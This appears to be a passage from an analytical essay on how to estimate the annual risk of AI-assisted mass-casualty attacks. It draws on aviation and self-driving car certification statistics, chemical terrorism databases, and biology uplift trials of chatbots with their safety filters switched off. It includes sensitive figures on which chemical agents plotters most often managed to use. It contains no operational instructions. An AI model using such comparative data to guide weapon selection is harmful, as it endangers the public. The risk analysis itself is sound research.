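Newer methods reduce the amount of testing by proving part of the result. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a simple safety monitor that can fail only on large inputs, which make up about 0.6% of its inputs. A mathematical solver proves in one step that the other 99.4% are harmless. The method then samples only the remaining inputs, where each trial is about 176 times as informative. In the paper's experiments on rare, concentrated failures, the method needed up to a hundredth as many runs as plain sampling. There is no comparable way to prove that such a large share of chatbot users will never attempt a mass killing.

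Some standards accept a record of safe use, but the record must be long. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), one international standard requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for the lowest of its four safety levels. The rule of three gives the same figure for a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours.

Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They roughly estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without trouble before the first incident, a sixth of what the lowest level requires. They add that a component usually has to be treated as a new one after a fault is fixed, so the count of trouble-free hours restarts.

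### Self-driving cars

American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

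That is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes that the cars kill no one. To show with 95% confidence and 80% power that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Measuring the cars' death rate also takes longer as they become safer.

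More frequent harms are much easier to test. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that the cars' rate is no higher. The hundred cars could cover that distance in two months.

The calculation has critics. In an online discussion reproduced by Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini declined to say whether the RAND researchers had chosen numbers to fit a conclusion, but defended the conclusion that the wait is long if accident-free driving is the only evidence. Zhao and colleagues shorten the wait by using other evidence as a prior, with conservative Bayesian inference to avoid claiming too much. Much of that evidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely, which engineers can verify more easily than the driving software.

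Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, tests of difficult scenarios and pilot programs that start small, along with rules that regulators revise as they learn. Developers of self-driving cars have relied heavily on simulation. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation by 2020.

Car companies can also gather data faster by adding cars, but researchers have no equivalent way to speed up data on attacks worldwide. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and that total grew more than fifteenfold over the next five years or so.

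### Aircraft and one failure in a billion hours

Aviation's best-known safety target is that any one catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

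By the rule of three, showing that one system meets the target would take 3 billion hours without the failure. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of such a failure at about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies about 100 million flight hours. The test would therefore take as many hours as thirty such fleets would fly in 30 years.

Designers instead assume that parts will fail. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told them to assume that any single part might fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to ensure that the aircraft could still land safely. They also had to allow for combinations of failures, except those they could show were extremely improbable. The circular's replacement, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), keeps the fail-safe principle and adds guidance on safety analysis and on controlling how manufacturers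 develop complex systems.

This works best for parts with known failure rates. An engineer can multiply the measured failure rates of two independent pumps to get a joint failure rate too low to measure directly. Software has no such rates. When the Airbus A320 introduced computer-dependent flight controls, the British regulator certified the plane even though the regulator's own head of avionics admitted, according to *Design for Validation*, that it could not fully verify the software.

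The FAA's 2024 circular exempts evacuation equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lighting, from the usual probability analysis because too many factors affect an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds. The agency instead requires particular design features or specific reliability tests for that equipment. An attack with AI help also depends on too many human factors for a reliable calculation, so this exemption may be a better precedent for AI safeguards than the billion-hour standard.

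### Whether 95% is the right standard

Critics of these long waits can object that 95% is an arbitrary standard. Scientists use it by convention, and it doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A government deciding whether to require a safeguard has to act on the evidence it has, and may have good reason to accept a weaker standard.

Lowering the confidence level shortens the wait, but ruling out a risk of 1.5% a year would still take decades. At a confidence level C, ruling out an annual rate λ takes −ln(1 − C)/λ silent years. For 1.5%, that is 200 years at 95% confidence and 107 years at 80%. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. That would still take 46 years, and an analyst using it would wrongly reject a true rate of 1.5% half the time. The four years to December 2026 rule out 1.5% at a confidence level of about 6%.

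The stronger part of the objection concerns the consequences of error, and Kaur offers a rule for weighing them. Let L be how many times worse it is to drop a precaution that was needed than to keep one that wasn't. The precaution is worth keeping as long as the odds that it is needed are above 1/L. Suppose the precaution is needed if the annual risk is 1.5% but not if the risk is 0.3%, and that these two risk levels were equally likely at the start.

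| Cost of dropping a needed precaution, relative to keeping a needless one | Silent years before dropping it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 58 |
| 20 times | 250 |
| 100 times | 384 |

Considering how bad each kind of mistake would be usually lengthens the silence needed to rule out a catastrophic risk. It also makes a precaution reasonable on evidence far too weak to establish the risk at 95% confidence. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 20 times worse than a needless safeguard should want the safeguard if the chance that it is needed is above about 5%.

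Precautions can also do harm. Kalra and Paddock warn that wrongly rejecting a safe self-driving car would lead to more deaths caused by human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that putting the cars on the road sooner might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, although an early crash could turn the public against them. Likewise, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens may also block medical researchers. If a precaution would do more harm than it prevents even when the risk is 1.5%, the right choice is to drop it without waiting for any years of silence.

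The present record doesn't make much difference in either case. Someone who starts from even odds would change their decision after four years without an attack only if they think dropping a needed precaution is between 1 and 1.05 times as bad as keeping a needless one. For everyone else, the choice depends on the odds they started with and how bad they think each mistake would be.

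## Evidence that could move the estimate sooner

An attack with more than 50 casualties comes at the end of a chain of events, and the earlier events happen far more often than attacks. Every year universities award many thousands of biology degrees, and about a dozen groups or individuals plot to use poisonous chemicals. By counting such events or studying parts of the chain in experiments, researchers can learn something about the attack rate without waiting centuries for attacks.

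### Splitting the rate into parts

A simple way to split the rate is

λ = N × a × s × h

where N is the number of people able to attempt an attack, a is the share of them who try in a given year, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and h is the share of successes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Righetti's model of lone attackers is a longer version of this formula.

The formula is most useful for estimating how much AI has changed the risk. If AI makes attempts five times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else, the attack rate rises fivefold, whatever the values of N, a and h. An experiment that tests how much AI raises the chance of success can therefore measure the increase, even though nobody knows how many people want to commit mass murder. The assumption that nothing else changes is the weak point, because more people may try once they expect to succeed.

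Estimating the rate itself requires multiplying all four parts, and their uncertainties multiply too. Suppose an analyst knows three of the parts to within a factor of 3 in either direction, and the share who try to within a factor of 10. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty in the product is a factor F, where

ln F = √[(ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 10)²]

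This gives a factor of about 20 in either direction. The table shows how much that factor falls if the analyst measures some of the parts exactly.

| Parts measured exactly | Remaining uncertainty in either direction |
|---|---|
| None | Factor of 20 |
| One of the three better-known parts | Factor of 16 |
| All three better-known parts | Factor of 10 |
| Only the share who try | Factor of 7 |

So even knowing exactly how often people succeed in the laboratory would barely narrow the estimate of the attack rate. The same problem explains why the upper end of Righetti's 90% range for the annual risk without AI is seventy times the lower end. Measuring the share of people who try would help most, but no experiment can measure it.

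### Chemical plots

There are good data on one part, the share of chemical plots that get as far as using a chemical. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a database of terrorism involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which then held 517 events from 1990 to 2017. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) uses a version that runs to 2020 and contains about 400 cases of ideologically motivated people pursuing chemical weapons. About half of those cases ended in the use of a chemical.

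With 200 uses in 400 cases, the 95% interval for the share is about 45% to 55%. That is very precise for this subject, but the figure is an average, and the share varies widely between chemicals.

| Chemical | Cases of interest, pursuit or use | Cases of use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butyric acid | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Chlorine | 41 | 27 | 66% |
| VX | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Mustard agent | 15 | 6 | 40% |
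| Hydrogen cyanide | 47 | 14 | 30% |
| Sarin | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Sodium cyanide | 23 | 2 | 9% |

The share is 100% for butyric acid, whose main effect is a bad smell, and 20% for sarin, though with so few cases the 95% interval for sarin runs from about 6% to 44%. Applying the overall 50% to nerve agents could easily put the estimate off by a factor of two or more.

An attacker can also use a chemical without killing or injuring anywhere near 50 people. The database has a category for more serious cases, "heightened interest", but a case can qualify with only five casualties, or with none if it involved a warfare agent. The size of that category can't stand in for h, the share of successes above the threshold. Estimating h would require counting the victims of each use.

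### Biological attempts without an epidemic

Records kept by University of Maryland researchers list 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, which killed 19 people in total and injured 59. None of them started an epidemic, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on the chance of an epidemic is about 2.4% per event.

This bound assumes that every event had the same chance of starting an epidemic, which is false. At least 82 involved ricin, botulinum toxin or anthrax, none of which normally spreads from person to person. Removing them leaves 41 events, 32 of which involved an unknown agent, and raises the bound to 7%. The bound also assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones, but people who worry about AI expect it to change both the choice of agent and the chance of success.

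As with users and conversations, counting events instead of years does not change the annual bound of 3/31, or about 0.097 epidemics a year. A tighter bound requires estimating at least one part of the calculation from evidence outside the record, such as an experiment.

### The Active Site trial

The largest such experiment so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

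The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The organizers told them what to achieve but not how, and the inventory of materials included things they did not need. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Together these tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

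Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

AI may have helped with intermediate steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, chosen after they had seen the data, which estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

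These numbers are small, but they are strong evidence against a very large effect. The observed result is about 39 times as probable if AI made no difference as it is if AI made novices five times as likely to complete the core tasks, even at the baseline success rate most favorable to the fivefold hypothesis. Four years without an attack favor an annual risk of 0.3% over 1.5% by a factor of only 1.05, and reaching a factor of 39 would take about 300 attack-free years. This comparison makes the trial look more informative about attack risk than it is, because the trial tested for a fivefold rise in laboratory success, not in attacks.

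The evidence against a doubling is much weaker, with a ratio of about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but far fewer people finished than they expected. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants also differed from the people who cause the most concern. Most were undergraduates who could use the chatbots only during sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. A biologist who already knows how to handle cells might ask better questions and spot wrong answers. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a lone attacker would have to acquire without attracting attention.

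### Newer models

The trial's results are already old because four new leading models came out while it was running, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year and says this one cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a major biology benchmark. In the meantime, companies could release models and strengthen their safeguards if a later trial showed a need, but this would not work for downloadable models.

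*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalyses the participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations from the DNA-assembly task, and suggests that a repeat of the study could turn out differently. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly, but only 12 succeeded. Those counts had suggested that poor manual technique was the problem.

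But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the manual work may have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Much of the failure came from bad advice on a problem that a computer can solve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

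If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes at this task instead of 12. That figure is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. It also covers only one of the three tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues still describe laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. Most public studies since 2025 have tested tasks done at a desk. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites one such study, in which novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

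*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one of Amazon's models helped non-experts plan attacks with at least 100 casualties. Participants wrote plans with or without the model, and specialists graded them without knowing which had AI help. The plans covered getting materials, making a weapon, delivering it and avoiding detection, most of which the Active Site trial left out. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. A specialist's opinion that a plan would work is weaker evidence than a finished sample, but nobody can ethically test the other stages of an attack.

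### Forecasts before and after the trial

Parry and colleagues report that the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. All three groups' predictions were too high.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
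| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have practiced a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. There were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

The panel also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

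A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is far more than four years without an attack would usually justify. If the prior mean of 0.3% carries the weight of 333 years of observation, reaching 0.2% would take about 167 years without an attack, or less than two if it carries the weight of only 3.3 years. The trial may not account for all of the change, because the panelists had also seen one another's forecasts by then.

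The panel also said that if a later trial had a different result, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would thus raise the estimated risk about 2.3-fold. This is roughly what one would expect if a third of the risk came from people who could become capable with such help, and the rest from accidents, states and people who need no help.

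They did not expect such a result soon. The median forecast for the AI group in a repeat of the trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size would probably fail to detect even the increase forecast for 2030. If 6.6% succeeded with the internet alone, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11% would require roughly 500 people in each group. That is a large trial, but it could provide evidence much sooner than watching for attacks. At a rate of 1.5% a year, it would take 107 years to have an 80% chance of seeing even one attack.

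### From the laboratory to an attack

Skeptics object that success in a laboratory task may be weak evidence about attacks. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that real weapons work needs expensive facilities that are hard to assemble unnoticed. A trial that supplies the laboratory can therefore overestimate how much AI helps an attacker. It can also underestimate that help, because a determined attacker may keep going for much longer than eight weeks. Ho and Berg think that even good laboratory trials may not settle the question.

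Researchers also disagree about whether attackers' inexperience protects anyone. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so it would be a mistake to rely on attackers' lack of practice. The trial provides some evidence for each side. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard, but very few people in either group completed all three core tasks.

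The objection is right that the trials are a poor guide to the size of the risk. Transformer reports that Anthropic itself is unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. But the objection is a less convincing reason to ignore the trials. Someone who cannot make a virus with every material provided is unlikely to make one in a garage, so a low success rate is reassuring even if a high one would be hard to interpret.

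Failed plots could help connect the two. START (2025), from the Maryland consortium that maintains the attack records, suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do. It finds that violent non-state groups and individuals generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. If investigators recorded why each plot failed, researchers could see how often the plotters lacked something a chatbot can teach. The records would need to distinguish a plotter whom the police caught buying equipment from one who had the equipment but could not make it work.

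Researchers could also compare chemical plots before and after chatbots became common. The National Academies' figures imply about 13 cases a year, half of which reached the point of use. If AI had raised that share to 70%, four years of new cases would give about an 80% chance of detecting the change, provided the records stayed equally complete and the police got no better at stopping plots. To find out whether AI caused the change, researchers would need to know which plotters had used it and what answers they got. AI companies have some of that information, but the misuse they have disclosed so far mostly shows what people asked for rather than what they were able to do with the answers.
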